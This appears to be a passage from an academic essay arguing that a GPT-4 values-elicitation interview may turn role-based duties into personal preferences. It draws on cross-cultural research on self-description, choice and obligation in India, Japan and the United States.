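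How well this protects a duty depends on whether people notice that it is missing and whether the chatbot acts when they do. The Christian woman's objections had no visible effect on her card, and none of them mentioned the missing commandment. Kohlberg's critics could go back to the transcripts behind the scores, but a model trained on a moral graph would have only the cards.

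## When "Who am I?" is asked with and without a setting

Research on self-description includes the same person's answers to different questions, which Kohlberg's critics seldom had. Participants only have to say who they are, which is simpler than responding to a moral dilemma and makes it easier to see how the question affects the answer.

Much of the research uses the Twenty Statements Test, which the American sociologists Kuhn and McPartland published in 1954. Participants complete "I am..." or answer "Who am I?" twenty times, and researchers sort the answers into categories such as traits ("I am friendly") and social roles ("I am a daughter"). The test appeals to researchers who compare cultures because participants use their own words instead of rating statements written in another country. But some psychologists suspect that the wording "I am..." biases answers towards the individual.

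### The same students, asked twice

In 1989 the psychologist Steven Cousins compared 111 American and 159 Japanese students. The students completed the "I am..." lines, and he analysed each student's five most important answers. Straight afterwards they described themselves again, this time as they were at home, at school and with close friends.

When "Who am I?" was asked without a setting, the Americans mostly answered with traits. *Culture and the Self* (Markus and Kitayama, 1991) gives "I am optimistic" as a typical American answer and "I play tennis on the weekend" as a typical Japanese one. When the question named a setting, the Japanese students used more plain traits than the Americans, who now tended to qualify theirs, as in "I am sometimes lazy at home".

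In *Culture, method, and the content of self-concepts* (2007), del Prado, Church and colleagues calculated the percentages below from Cousins's published data. A pure trait is a trait stated without qualification. Personal attributes include pure traits, preferences, wishes and activities. Some answers fit neither of the last two columns.

| | Pure traits | All personal attributes | Roles and other social attributes |
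|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, no setting | 58% | 76% | 9% |
| Americans, setting named | 26% | 87% | 3% |
| Japanese, no setting | 19% | 57% | 27% |
| Japanese, setting named | 41% | 83% | 5% |

A researcher who asked "Who am I?" only without a setting could have concluded that Japanese students rarely think of themselves as having traits, while one who asked it only with a setting could have concluded that they do so more than Americans.

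Cousins thought that "I am..." separates people from the situations in which they normally think about themselves, which made the task artificial for the Japanese students. When asked to describe themselves at home, they could picture who was there and what was going on, and they generalised freely. The Americans found the question easier without a setting because they were used to describing a self that stays the same everywhere. They took the mention of home as a restriction and answered as if to warn that they might be different elsewhere.

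### What happened to the roles

The last column of the table shows that students mentioned roles and other social attributes less often when the question included a setting. Among Japanese students, the share of answers mentioning them was 27% without a setting and 5% with one. The American share also fell. Critics of the values-card interview therefore can't cite these results as evidence that leaving out a setting suppresses mentions of roles.

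Perhaps the setting in the question had already supplied the role. Someone describing herself at home with her parents doesn't need to add that she is a daughter, so she says what she is like there. The order of the tasks could also have mattered. As del Prado and colleagues point out, students who had just completed one description may have looked for a different kind of thing to say in the next. We can't tell these explanations apart from the figures, because the version without a setting came first.

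A missing setting might still suppress roles in a values-card interview, even though it didn't in Cousins's test. The Japanese students in that test could easily complete "I am..." with a role. A role is a less natural answer to "What do you pay attention to when you choose?", because "I pay attention to being a daughter" is an odd thing to say. Most people would name something they notice, such as whether their father looks tired. This is an inference from the wording of the two questions, and checking it would take an experiment.

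The same figures suggest a problem with the obvious remedy of putting the participant's role into the question. If the chatbot asks Irene what she paid attention to *as the eldest daughter*, she might reply, "That he couldn't manage on his own." Her answer is clear when read with the question, but on a card by itself it could have come from the nurse. The question might remind her of her duty and also give her a reason not to mention it, so the card-writing prompt would need an instruction to include the role from the question.

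### A setting that belongs to someone else

MGE's scenarios give participants a setting, but it is the situation of the stranger who wrote to ChatGPT. For example, a participant who considers how to answer the ten-year-old's parent may have no children.

This could puzzle someone who reasons from roles. The boy's grandmother, his teacher and a passer-by owe him different things and have different rights to tell his parent what to do. The participant is none of these people, so she may fall back on advice that anyone could give, which would leave out whatever depends on a particular role.

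By the time the chatbot asks what she pays attention to in her own choices, the conversation has moved away from the scenario and has not turned to an occasion from her own life. At this point the interview most resembles the bare "I am..." format.

Asking for a personal story partly solves the problem. A story has a time, a place and other people in it, so the participant usually appears as somebody's sister, employee or friend. But the interviewer asks for a story only as a fallback, so someone who talks fluently about what she notices may never be asked for one. A story also may not involve a duty. The Christian woman told one about a time when she was thinking mainly of herself.

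Klingefjord and colleagues object to averaging people's values partly because people's contexts differ. One person lives in a city and another in a small town, and one is single while another has a family of twelve. But the contexts in their moral graph are short phrases that a language model draws from the scenarios. One such phrase, "When advising someone in distress", describes the chatbot's situation. The graph's formal definition includes scenarios, contexts, users, values and the links between values, but no separate entry for the position from which a user spoke.

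They also want cards that aren't closely tied to one occasion, because a model will face situations that no participant discussed. To test whether cards could apply beyond their original scenario, they showed each participant a mix of cards from that participant's scenario and the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply in the participant's own. Participants picked cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from the others 38.3% of the time.

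The result is less impressive than it looks, because the software had chosen the cards for being similar to the participant's own. Still, it shows what kind of card the researchers wanted. "Care Owed to a Father" might do badly on this test, since it is irrelevant to a user's question about the weapons of January 6th, while a card about helping people see things clearly could apply almost anywhere. If developers judge cards by how widely they apply, they will tend to prefer cards that are no longer tied to a role.

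### Paragraphs, company and language

Del Prado and colleagues tested whether the "I am..." format itself affects what people write. They recruited 585 students in the United States, Australia, Mexico and the Philippines. In one class session, the students had ten minutes to write at least a paragraph that would give a reader a good idea of who they were. A week later, they had ten minutes to complete fifteen "I am..." lines. Neither task named a setting, and coders used the same categories for both.

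| | Pure traits: "I am..." lines | Pure traits: paragraphs | Social identities: "I am..." lines | Social identities: paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 45% | 10% | 21% | 30% |
| Australia | 39% | 9% | 17% | 25% |
| Mexico | 54% | 13% | 8% | 16% |
| Philippines | 41% | 13% | 8% | 27% |

In all four countries, students who could write freely used far fewer traits and mentioned their families, friends, religion and other social identities more often. The figure for social identities more than tripled among Filipino students. This small change in the task affected the answers more than most differences between countries did.

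This gives some support for using stories in the values-card interview, because people seem to mention others more readily when they write continuous prose. But preferences, goals, activities and attitudes replaced many of the traits, rising from 9% to 41% among the Americans. A participant who talks freely may therefore talk mostly about what she likes and hopes for. The students were also describing themselves in general, whereas the chatbot asks for a story about living by a value.

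The people present can affect the answers too. In a 2001 study by Kanagawa, Cross and Markus, 128 American and 128 Japanese female students answered "Who are you?" either with an authority figure, with a peer, in a group or alone. The Japanese women's answers varied more across these conditions. Overall, though, the two nationalities didn't differ in how often they mentioned social memberships and roles, and the Americans mentioned friends and family more. A values-card participant describes herself only to a chatbot, so her card may miss what she would have said to her priest or her sister.

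Language may also matter. In 1997 Watkins and Gerong reported answers that 157 Filipino students had given in English. Pure traits made up 55% of the answers and social attributes 1%. The Filipino students in the 2007 study answered in their own language, and on the "I am..." lines 41% of their answers were pure traits and 8% were social attributes. Del Prado and colleagues suggest that answering in English may have led the earlier students to adapt to American values.

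That comparison is weak because the studies also differed in their wording and coding. Among Americans alone, the share of pure traits ranges from 18% to 58% across the studies. The comparison is still a reason to run any trial in Manila in Filipino, even with participants who speak excellent English.

### Students, villagers and the coders' categories

Nearly all this research used students, who may differ less from country to country than other people do. In a 1997 study in Kenya, Ma and Schoeneman found that social attributes made up 16% of Kenyan college students' answers, close to the 12% for a group of American students. The figure was 57% among urban workers, 76% among Maasai villagers and 84% among Samburu villagers.

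Each group had only 10 to 21 people. The researchers also had to ask the questions aloud when people couldn't read, which may have encouraged social answers. Even so, the gap within Kenya is so wide that it would be unwise to treat a country's students as representative of everyone in it. The values-card interview could have the same problem. Participants have to find it online and type their replies, so a trial might find little difference between Nairobi and Chicago because the sample left out the people most likely to answer in terms of roles.

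Coding creates another problem, because the scheme that del Prado and colleagues used has no category for duties. It counts "I am the last child" as a social identity, but wanting to help others as a personal aspiration. If Irene had written "My father's care is mine to do", one coder might have called it a belief and another an activity. Either way, the scheme would have wrongly recorded it as a personal attribute.

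The researchers tried to separate aims that a person can pursue alone from those that involve other people. Their coders couldn't agree often enough, so the main analysis combined the two. When the researchers looked separately at the answers most coders agreed on, they found no consistent difference between the individualistic and collectivistic countries.

These problems make it hard to say how many people think in roles, but some findings have more support than others. In the fifteen earlier studies that del Prado and colleagues reviewed, Americans usually gave more pure traits than people in Japan, Korea or India, though not more than people in Hong Kong. There is much less support for the idea that people in collectivistic countries name more roles. Americans in New York mentioned more social identities than Koreans, and in the 2007 study Americans and Australians mentioned more than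 Mexicans and Filipinos on the "I am..." lines. Similarly, national differences were uneven and sometimes small on the rating scales that Oyserman and colleagues reviewed.

Cousins's reversal has been tested less than either of these claims. Of the fifteen studies, only his compared the bare format with descriptions at home, at school and with friends. The broader point that format changes the answers has better support, because the 2007 study used a different pair of tasks and found a large effect on traits in four countries.

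### Describing oneself and giving a reason

Even a perfect description of who someone is wouldn't explain why she made a choice. A woman can write "I am a daughter" without ever basing a decision on being one, and Irene might well have described herself as stubborn. The students in the 2007 study weren't very consistent even between two self-descriptions. Those who mentioned many social identities on the "I am..." lines were only slightly more likely than others to do so in their paragraphs (correlations between 0.21 and 0.33).

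Two older studies that Markus and Kitayama discuss come closer to what a values card records. In the first, published in 1984, Shweder and Bourne asked people in India and the United States to describe acquaintances. They found no context in 46% of the American descriptions, compared with 20% of the Indian ones. Regardless of class or education, Indians were more likely to say what a person did and to whom.

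Markus and Kitayama illustrate the difference with a man who "does not disclose secrets". They say Americans are more likely to call him discreet. The word may be accurate, but, like the doctor's restated duty of confidence, it leaves out the people whose secrets he keeps. A language model that summarizes what people do in general phrases could also leave out whom a duty is owed to, even when the participant had said so clearly.

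In the second study, also from 1984, Joan Miller asked Americans and Indian Hindus to describe good and bad things that people they knew had done, and to explain why those people had done them. On average, 40% of the Americans' reasons referred to the person's general character, compared with under 20% of the Hindus'.

The two groups might have been describing different kinds of behaviour, so Miller also had them explain the same incidents. One was a motorcycle accident in India. The driver, an attorney on his way to court, left his injured passenger at a hospital without waiting to learn how serious the injury was, and the passenger died. The Americans attributed the driver's behaviour to his character in 36% of their explanations, for example by calling him irresponsible. They referred to his circumstances, including his duty to be in court, in 17%. For the Indians, the figures were 15%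 and 32%.

Here people mentioned a role when asked an ordinary question about why somebody did something. They already knew from the story that the driver was an attorney with work to do in court, so they could use his position to explain what he did. If people explain their own choices the same way, the chatbot might draw out more about roles by getting a story first and then simply asking, "Why did you do that?" It could ask about attention later, to fill in the details.

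But the Hindu participant who reported the accident thought the driver had done wrong. The duty to be in court helped explain why he left but didn't excuse him. A values card should contain only duties the participant stands by, so when a role comes up in a story, the interviewer still has to ask whether the participant thinks it was right to do what the role required.

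## Studies in India and the United States of whether a duty feels chosen

In Miller's motorcycle story, other people explained what the driver had done, and he never had to say whether he saw it as a choice. A values-card participant explains her own actions, and the interviewer asks what she pays attention to when she *chooses*. That wording implies that she regards what she did as a choice. The card writers' rule against "internalized norms" also implies that what other people require of her is less her own than what she wants. Psychologists have examined both assumptions, mostly by comparing Indians with Americans.

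### What counts as a choice

Most scientists say that someone makes a choice if more than one option is available. In the Stanford dissertation *Cultural variation in choice and its consequences*, Savani (2010) argued that whether someone makes a choice also depends on how people see what they are doing, and that Americans see actions as choices more readily than Indians do.

Savani first asked people about the choices they had made during the day, and Americans reported significantly more than Indians did. Because an American's day might simply contain more choices, an experimenter in the next two studies subtly led all the participants through the same series of actions. Chernyak and Kushnir (2011), who discuss the research in a paper on children's ideas of free will, give selecting a pen to write with as an example. Americans were again more likely to say they had made choices. Savani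 then showed people a video of an actor spending time in his apartment, and Americans counted more choices in it than Indians did.

Savani published much of this work in 2010 with the psychologist Hazel Markus and three others. *The Paradoxical Consequences of Choice* (Madan et al., 2020), a review that Savani and Markus co-wrote, also reports that when an experimenter offered everyone a single option, some people still thought they had a choice and others didn't.

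The gap was wider for important real-life decisions, which Americans were even more likely to see as choices and Indians even less likely. This is awkward for a values-card interviewer, who will want to hear about important decisions.

But Indians were *more* likely to see an action as a choice if it involved responding to another person, which is evidence against the crude idea that they feel pushed around by their relatives. Responding to another person made no difference for Americans. Looking after a sick father is both important and a response to another person, so the two findings about Indians suggest opposite answers for someone like Irene.

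### When there was nothing to choose

None of these studies included an open interview, so we can only infer how a participant would answer the chatbot. Suppose Suresh, an accountant in Bangalore, lives with his widowed mother. She moved in the week after his father's funeral, and nobody discussed it. The chatbot shows him a message from a user wondering whether to put a parent in a care home. Suresh replies that a mother lives with her son, and the chatbot asks what he pays attention to when he makes a choice like this.

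Suresh might look for something that does feel like a choice, such as picking a hospital for his mother's heart operation last year. He compared the surgeons' records, the distance from home and whether the nurses spoke Kannada, and he could talk about this at length. The card would be detailed and accurate, and he would probably approve it, but it would only describe how he chose a hospital. A son who had put his mother in a home could have chosen the hospital in exactly the same way.

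Suresh might instead treat his mother's arrival as a decision and work out what he must have considered. She would have been lonely living alone, a good care home would have taken most of his salary, and his children would hear her stories. He believes all of this, but none of it crossed his mind at the time. A values card based on these reasons would imply that he might have decided differently if care homes were cheap.

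People can invent reasons like these without lying. In a Swedish experiment from 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the photograph the person had not picked. Most people didn't notice, and many explained why they had picked it, sometimes mentioning features that only the wrong face had.

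Where his mother lives matters far more to Suresh than which of two strangers is better looking, and he would notice if the chatbot got that wrong. But he can't check his reasons against a memory of deliberating, because he has none.

Invented deliberation would also be harder for anyone else to detect. A reader of the transcript could see that Suresh had changed the subject from living with his mother to choosing a hospital, but not that he had first thought of his reasons during the interview. He might also say, as Irene did, that there wasn't much to choose. That would be his most informative answer, provided the interviewer didn't treat it as a failure to answer.

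### Whether the word "choose" matters

MGE's defenders could say that this gives too much weight to one verb. In ordinary English, "when you choose" may mean little more than "when you do this sort of thing", and most participants will understand it that way.

Madan et al. give some reason to think the word "choice" has an effect. In one experiment they review, some people listed choices they had made the previous day and others listed things they had done. Those who had listed choices were less disturbed by the gap between a chief executive's pay and an average worker's. In another study, people who had just made trivial choices felt less empathy for a poor child. Madan et al. suggest that thinking in terms of choice draws attention to the decision maker and her preferences, and away from other people. In a later experiment, students in Singapore who had recalled choices were quicker to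 recognise words about independence, but not words about interdependence.

There is little evidence that an interviewer's wording would have the same effect, making a participant start to think about herself just as the chatbot asks what she values. Savani and Markus were partly reviewing their own experiments, and elsewhere in social psychology, findings that a brief task changes an unrelated judgment have often failed to replicate. The researchers also measured attitudes to inequality and to other people's misfortunes, not how people describe their own duties.

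In the study of empathy, the idea of choice also had a smaller effect in India than in the United States. Madan et al. caution that few researchers have directly compared such effects across cultures. But if that one result carries over to the interview, the word "choose" could change an American's account of her duties more than Suresh's. Madan et al. add that people in some cultures see choosing as a way to strengthen relationships or meet expectations. Suresh might hear the question that way and talk about his mother after all.

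### Choosing and liking

Research on preferences is more favorable to the interview. *Let your preference be your guide* (Savani, Markus and Conner, 2008) found that middle-class Indians took longer to choose than North Americans and were less likely to follow their own preferences. *Do You Always Choose What You Like?* found that Japanese participants also followed their preferences less than Americans did when choosing things such as a cup, umbrella or shirt. Subtle social cues made the Japanese participants follow their preferences more. The researchers suggest that in a culture where people usually think of themselves in relation to others, a subtle reminder of other people draws attention to the self.

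A system that inferred people's values from what they pick would therefore misread Indian and Japanese people more often than Americans. MGE avoids this by having participants explain their criteria for choosing. A participant can tell the chatbot that she took the plain cup because her sister wanted the blue one, which her choice alone would not show.

In *When norms loom larger than the self*, Savani, Wadhwa and colleagues (2015) asked Americans and Indians how most people would regard someone who chose mainly by her own preferences. Both groups thought others would approve of her less than of someone who also considered other things, so the difference between the countries may not lie in what people think others approve of. An American who tells a chatbot what she personally wants may know that people around her expect her to consider other things too.

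### Helping because others expect it

Joan Miller has studied whether a duty can feel like one's own for much of her career, with various colleagues. In *Culture and the role of choice in agency* (2011), Miller, Das and Chakravarthy reported three studies with American and Indian adults. They compared how people viewed helping a friend when others strongly expected it and when others expected it only weakly. They also asked about helping family and strangers, and gave participants a questionnaire about their motivation.

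Americans associated less satisfaction and choice with helping when others strongly expected it. Indians associated equal satisfaction and choice with helping whether or not others strongly expected it. Expectations to help family and friends were also positively correlated with satisfaction and a sense of choice among Indians, but not among Americans.

This seems to contradict Savani, whose Indian participants saw fewer choices than Americans did. But Savani asked whether an action was a choice at all, whereas Miller and her colleagues studied how much choice people associate with helping, which is closer to whether they help willingly. People can do something willingly without having considered an alternative. Suresh didn't take his mother in against his will, even though he didn't choose to in Savani's sense.

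In the values-card interview, the wording "When you choose" prompts participants to recall selecting among options, while the check on living well is closer to asking whether they act willingly. Suresh could have almost nothing to say about selecting and still say wholeheartedly that living with his mother is part of a good life. Since the chatbot asks about choosing first, it may never get to the question about living well, which he could answer.

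Miller's results also help explain why the rule against internalised norms might seem sensible in the United States. If Americans feel less choice when others expect them to help, an expectation is a reasonable warning sign that someone doesn't really want to help. It would be a poor warning sign for the Indian participants, so an interviewer who applied the rule in Bangalore could reject duties that people found just as satisfying as help that others hardly expected.

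*A Cultural Psychology of Agency*, an overview of this line of research, states more broadly that Americans tend to treat helping the people in their lives as a personal choice, while Indians tend to treat it as a duty that comes with a role.

*I Felt a Strong Obligation to Help* (Romens, Tuan and colleagues, 2019) compared the experiences of Indians and European Americans who had given someone support. Themes of obligation were associated with negative feeling only among the European Americans. This was a conference poster, so it deserves less weight than the studies by Miller and her colleagues, but its finding is consistent with theirs.

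### Strangers, disliked brothers and a stolen ticket

Americans also recognise duties to help. In 1990 Miller, David Bersoff and Robin Harwood asked Indians and Americans about people who had failed to help someone, varying how serious the need was and who needed the help. Indians regarded the failure as a moral matter in every case. Americans mostly did so only if a life was at stake, or if a parent had ignored a child's moderately serious need. Otherwise they tended to think that helping was up to the person.

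A values-card interview might record an American's duty to her small child as a duty reasonably well, because she and the interview's designers agree that it is one. A daughter's duty to a father who could afford a nurse is much more likely to sound like a personal decision, even if she doesn't see it that way.

Later, Miller and Bersoff asked whether people have less responsibility to help a brother or a colleague they don't much like. Americans thought they did, while liking made little difference to Indians' answers. Kohlberg's interviewers similarly asked whether it mattered if Heinz loved his wife. If the Americans meant what they said, affection is sometimes part of why they think a duty binds them. "Loving Presence" would then be a fairer card for some American daughters than it is for Irene, since their duty might weaken if their love did.

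Miller and Bersoff's best-known study, from 1992, set a duty to a particular person against a rule of justice. In one story, Ben is travelling to his best friend's wedding to deliver the rings. Someone steals his wallet, and he can't get the money for a train ticket. Then he sees one in the unattended coat of a well-dressed stranger who could afford another ticket. Ben must either steal it or fail to deliver the rings to his friend.

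Indians were much more likely than Americans to say that Ben should get the rings to the wedding, even if he had to take a stranger's ticket. They also tended to regard his obligation to his friend as a moral one, whereas Americans more often saw it as a personal matter. But Ben also has a duty to the stranger not to take the ticket. MGE could miss that duty just as easily, by turning it into a card about how good it feels to be honest.

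An interviewer who knew only that Indians, on average, put relationships before justice would have guessed wrong about Babaji, the Hindu man who wouldn't let a husband steal medicine for his wife. Babaji might have been more lenient with Ben, since he could imagine stealing for somebody else but not for one's own family.

The study also made people choose between two actions the researchers had picked. The story already included the obligation to the friend, so nobody had to think of it themselves. In an open interview the participant has to bring it up, and these results can't show how often Indians or Americans would.

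### Wanting to and having to

Emma Buchtel, a psychologist in Hong Kong, has studied the same question in East Asia. In *A Sense of Obligation* (2018), she and her colleagues compared people from Confucian-heritage cultures with people from Western European-heritage cultures. The Westerners judged people who acted from obligation more harshly than people who acted because they wanted to.

The researchers also asked participants about their own actions, partly with a daily diary. People of Confucian heritage more often wanted to do what they had to do, and obligation was linked to more positive emotions for them than in the other group. Acting on one's own wishes went with positive emotions in both groups, so the Confucian-heritage participants weren't indifferent to what they wanted.

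A diary is more like a values-card interview than a story about Ben is, because people report on things they have done. But the researchers asked about obligation directly, whereas in an interview with MGE's chatbot it comes up only if the participant mentions it. A woman who felt that she both wanted and had to visit her grandmother might truthfully tell the chatbot only about the wanting, because that is closer to what it asked.

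Buchtel (2020), in *The joy of obligation*, goes further and argues that Confucian heritage culture makes meeting one's obligations more satisfying. This weakens the suspicion that someone who cites a duty must be suppressing what she really wants. But satisfaction would be a poor thing to record on a card by itself. If Suresh's card recorded only his satisfaction at having his mother in the house, a chatbot could use it to tell a miserable son that he had no reason to take his mother in.

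### Internalised duties in self-determination theory

The best psychological defence of the interview comes from self-determination theory, which the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. They think people everywhere need autonomy, by which they mean endorsing what one does rather than being independent of other people. Someone who endorses what she is doing acts autonomously even if the idea came from her parents and she does it for their sake.

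According to the theory, a norm that began outside a person can motivate her in several ways. The table shows how four of them would apply to Suresh.

| Kind of motivation | Why Suresh lives with his mother |
|---|---|
| External | His uncles would cut him off if he didn't. |
| Introjected | He would be ashamed of himself. |
| Identified | He believes that a son should do this. |
| Integrated | He has thought about it, and it fits with everything else he believes about families. |

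All four versions of Suresh could have learned the same norm from the same parents. Deci and Ryan use the word *internalisation* for coming to accept a norm as one's own, and on their account a fully internalised norm is a source of autonomy. The card writers' checklist uses nearly the same word as a reason to reject a value. It may be meant to exclude only norms that work through shame, like the one in the second row of the table. There is good reason to be suspicious of those norms, but an interviewer who follows the checklist's wording will also reject the norms in the last two rows.

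Valery Chirkov, Ryan and two colleagues tested the theory in 2003 with 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Participants considered cultural practices and rated to what extent they would follow each one for reasons like those in the table. People whose reasons were more autonomous reported greater well-being in all four countries. The researchers concluded that autonomy differs from individualism, because a person can follow a collectivist practice autonomously.

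On this view, asking people what matters to them needn't exclude duty. Suresh can answer that it matters to him that his mother lives with her son, and this answer is as much about himself as any American's. Wainryb and Turiel argue that duty and personal choice coexist in people everywhere, and if they are right, we would expect answers like his.

Chirkov and colleagues also found that people internalised practices based on equality more fully than practices based on hierarchy. So an interviewer has more reason to ask whether a wife endorses a norm of obeying her husband than whether friends endorse a norm of helping each other. The wife may still endorse the norm, and the interviewer can only find out by asking. Her answer would make no difference under a rule that rejected all internalised norms or one that accepted them all.

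Self-determination theory doesn't identify the reason a duty binds. Suresh would agree that he believes a son should do this whether he was thinking of scripture, gratitude or a promise he made at his father's bedside. If the chatbot establishes that he endorses the duty and then writes "what feels IMPORTANT to me about family", it has confirmed that the duty is his but left out his reason for it. His endorsement is a good reason for the card to state the duty itself, rather than only what feels important to him.

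Buchtel and colleagues object instead that placing motives on a scale from controlled to autonomous assumes a Western view of motivation, and they propose a view based on roles. A common scoring method illustrates their concern. Researchers double the integrated rating, add the identified one, then subtract the introjected rating and twice the external one. If Suresh rates all four reasons 5 out of 5, his score is 10 + 5 − 5 − 10 = 0. A man who rates all four 1 out of 5 also scores 0, although he reports hardly any reason to live with his mother.

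Defenders of the theory can answer that researchers are free to report the four ratings separately. They can also say that feeling bound by a duty isn't the same as feeling pressured, so someone who says "I have to" out of conviction shouldn't rate the external reason highly. Irene wouldn't, since everyone around her was telling her to go to Rotterdam. That seems right, but then an interviewer can't tell from the words "I have to" whether someone is acting from conviction or pressure.

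### Children in Nepal and working-class Americans

The participants in Savani's 2008 study were middle-class Indians, and those in much of the other Indian research were students or people in cities. A woman in a village who looks after her husband's parents may have a very different idea of what she has chosen. The finding that Indians feel satisfied when they meet expectations is also an average, so some daughters-in-law may meet them without feeling satisfied.

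In a study published in 2013, Chernyak, Kushnir and two colleagues interviewed children aged 4 to 11 in Nepal and compared them with American children. Children in both countries thought that people could choose to follow their preferences but couldn't choose to do impossible things. Young children in both countries also thought that social obligations limited what a person could do. Older American children were less likely to think this.

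That last result suggests that Americans may learn to see duties as chosen, rather than starting out with that view. The researchers asked children about imagined people, so the result doesn't show how they would later explain their own decisions. But an interviewer who speaks of choosing to look after one's father may be using an idea that Americans acquire as they grow up and children elsewhere may not acquire to the same extent.

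Americans also differ by class in how they think of choice. When Stephens, Fryberg and Markus (2011), in *When choice does not equal freedom*, asked Americans to describe choice, working-class participants associated it less with freedom and more with difficulty and bad feelings than middle-class participants did. In another of their studies, people watched someone either choose a shirt for herself or accept one from somebody else, and working-class observers preferred the shirt she had accepted. Stephens and her colleagues concluded that attending to other people is often the norm in working-class settings.

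Those participants might find the chatbot's question about choosing as awkward as Suresh does, even though they share a language and a country with its designers. The 2023 trial of MGE may have included many such people. The institute didn't use class when it matched its sample to the US population, and the published satisfaction figures don't show whether working-class participants felt as well represented as everyone else.

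## When the interviewer is a language model

Human interviewers can also lead people away from a duty, as some of Kohlberg's may have done. In MGE, though, GPT-4 writes almost everything the participant reads after the opening message. It chooses the next question, sums up the last answer and writes the card, and it can turn a duty into a preference at each of these steps.

### Choosing the next question

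Most answers contain several things an interviewer could follow up. When Irene, who turned down Rotterdam, says "He couldn't manage, and I'm the eldest," GPT-4 could ask about her father's needs or about being the eldest. If it asks about his needs, she will describe the tablets and the bad nights, and her place in the family may not come up again.

Klingefjord and colleagues instruct the model to ask questions "until it can confidently articulate a value in this format". The interview therefore ends when GPT-4 has enough material for a card, whether or not the participant has given her reason. "I'm the eldest" is a complete reason, but it fills one line at most, while a memory with some feelings in it could fill four. GPT-4's questions may therefore move towards feelings even without an instruction to ask about them. This is a guess, but it would help explain why the chatbot asked the Christian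 woman which "feelings, thoughts, or moments" stood out. The move towards feelings is also partly deliberate, since Klingefjord and colleagues want the questions to turn slogans into something "more personal and relatable".

A question can also carry an assumption that the participant never made. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI interviewers and told both to avoid leading questions. Yet their screenshot of the chat window, which shows a sample conversation on another topic, includes a leading question. Someone says they were about 20 when they started thinking about the green transition, and the interviewer asks what specific event or experience at that age led them to it. Perhaps nothing in particular happened. The caption doesn't identify the interviewer as a person or a model, and either could easily have written the question. "What did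 you feel when you decided to stay?" would likewise assume that Irene had made a decision and that her feelings were part of it.

### Summing up the last answer

GPT-4 replied to the Christian woman six times before it showed her a card. Every reply told her something about herself, and five of the six used the words "It seems like". Instead of asking whether the description was right, each reply asked a different question, which she answered. When the chatbot asked about accuracy, after presenting the card, she objected repeatedly. She was willing to disagree, so the fact that she didn't dispute the earlier descriptions is poor evidence that she accepted them.

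She also began to use GPT-4's vocabulary. When it asked whether "these elements" opened up "new possibilities" and helped her towards "the right path", she repeated all three phrases in her reply. She took up "confident" and "aligned" in the same way in the next exchange, so her last two answers before GPT-4 wrote the card were partly in its words.

This makes the card harder to check. A sensible rule would allow a line only if something in the participant's own messages supports it. It would have excluded the feelings of loyalty and blessing, which she never mentioned. But it would have allowed the line about actions that align with religious beliefs, because she had said that the Bible helps her be "more aligned". To catch that line, a checker would have to see who used the word "aligned" first.

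GPT-4's own summaries can mislead it too. A chatbot like this normally writes each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier messages. Once it has written "you value life as sacred", that sentence stays in the conversation alongside her statement that life is sacred to God, and later questions can build on either one. If the card writer works from the same conversation, it also has both versions, and GPT-4's version, which describes what she values, is closer to what a card is supposed to contain.

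People agree with summaries for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. Survey researchers use the term *acquiescence* for the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content, and they find more of it in some countries than in others. Disagreeing with a summary can be even harder than disagreeing with a survey item, because the summary is usually true but incomplete. Suppose the chatbot tells Suresh, the accountant whose widowed mother lives with him, that being close to his family seems really important to him. Saying no would make him look as if he didn't care about them, so he says yes, and the conversation turns to closeness.

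The model's fluency adds to the problem. Someone typing in a second language on a phone may get back a sentence much better written than his own and conclude that it is what he meant. Sometimes he will be right, because good interviewers do find words for things people struggle to express. But Suresh's "yes" would look the same in the transcript whether the summary stated his reason or a different one.

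### The missing prompts

Klingefjord and colleagues omit the interview prompt and the card-writing prompt, which shaped every card, from their paper "for brevity" and refer readers to an open-source repository. They print only two much shorter prompts, used to sort chats afterward. Without the wording of the omitted prompts, one can only infer from the paper's description and the transcript what instructions GPT-4 received about norms, rules, duties and expectations.

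Klingefjord and colleagues describe the interview prompt fairly fully but say very little about the card-writing prompt, except that it turns attentional policies into a card. They add that they can tune how specific the cards are so that the cards apply to new situations. That aim is reasonable, but a duty can disappear as the wording gets more general, even if whoever adjusts the setting is only trying to make the cards more useful. "My father, whom the eldest must look after" might become "a parent who needs me" and then "people who need support".

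Anyone who reads the two prompts with duties in mind should check whether the card writer may add lines the participant didn't supply, and whether it may conclude that there is no value to write down. *The Culture Within* (2026), a study of how language models reason about culture, includes a prompt that settles both points for a related task, matching a documented cultural norm to values in a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The model may use only the norm it is given, and it may pick a value only if the norm states or strongly implies the motive behind that value. The prompt includes the warning that "A common convention does not automatically express a value" and allows an empty list, which will often be the right answer for greetings and table manners.

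That strictness is admirable, but it wouldn't protect Irene's duty. The scheme sorts values by motive, such as pleasure, achievement or care for the people close to you. Her rule about eldest children would probably be labelled as care, which the prompt illustrates with supporting the well-being of people one is close to. Schwartz's full scheme also has labels for tradition and for conformity to rules, which are closer to her rule, but "tradition" still leaves out her father and what she owes him. The model would lose the duty even though it had invented nothing. This isn't a flaw in the prompt as a benchmark tool, since its purpose is to label norms, not to record anyone's reasons. But it suggests that telling the card writer to add nothing would solve only part of the problem.

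To decide whether a new card matches an earlier one, the model must also judge whether both people would regard any difference between their lists as an oversight. Suppose Irene's list includes what she owes her father and another woman's otherwise identical list doesn't. The model has to guess, without asking the other woman, whether she forgot to mention this duty or doesn't believe in it. If it guesses wrong, Irene may see a card that leaves the duty out. She can still say that the card fits badly, but she won't know that a better one existed.

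### Indian and American writers with AI suggestions

The closest experimental evidence that a model's wording can pull people towards one culture comes from a study of writing, *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024). The researchers randomly assigned 118 Indian and American participants to write alone or with inline suggestions from an AI. The writing tasks were designed to bring out cultural practices and values. The researchers analysed the essays and logs of how participants had written them.

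Indian participants who received the suggestions wrote more like Westerners than Indians who didn't. The suggestions also helped the Americans more, and the Indians had to put in more effort to get a similar benefit. Agarwal and colleagues call the shift in style evidence of "AI colonialism". That is a strong term for an experiment with 118 people, but random assignment makes the shift itself hard to dismiss.

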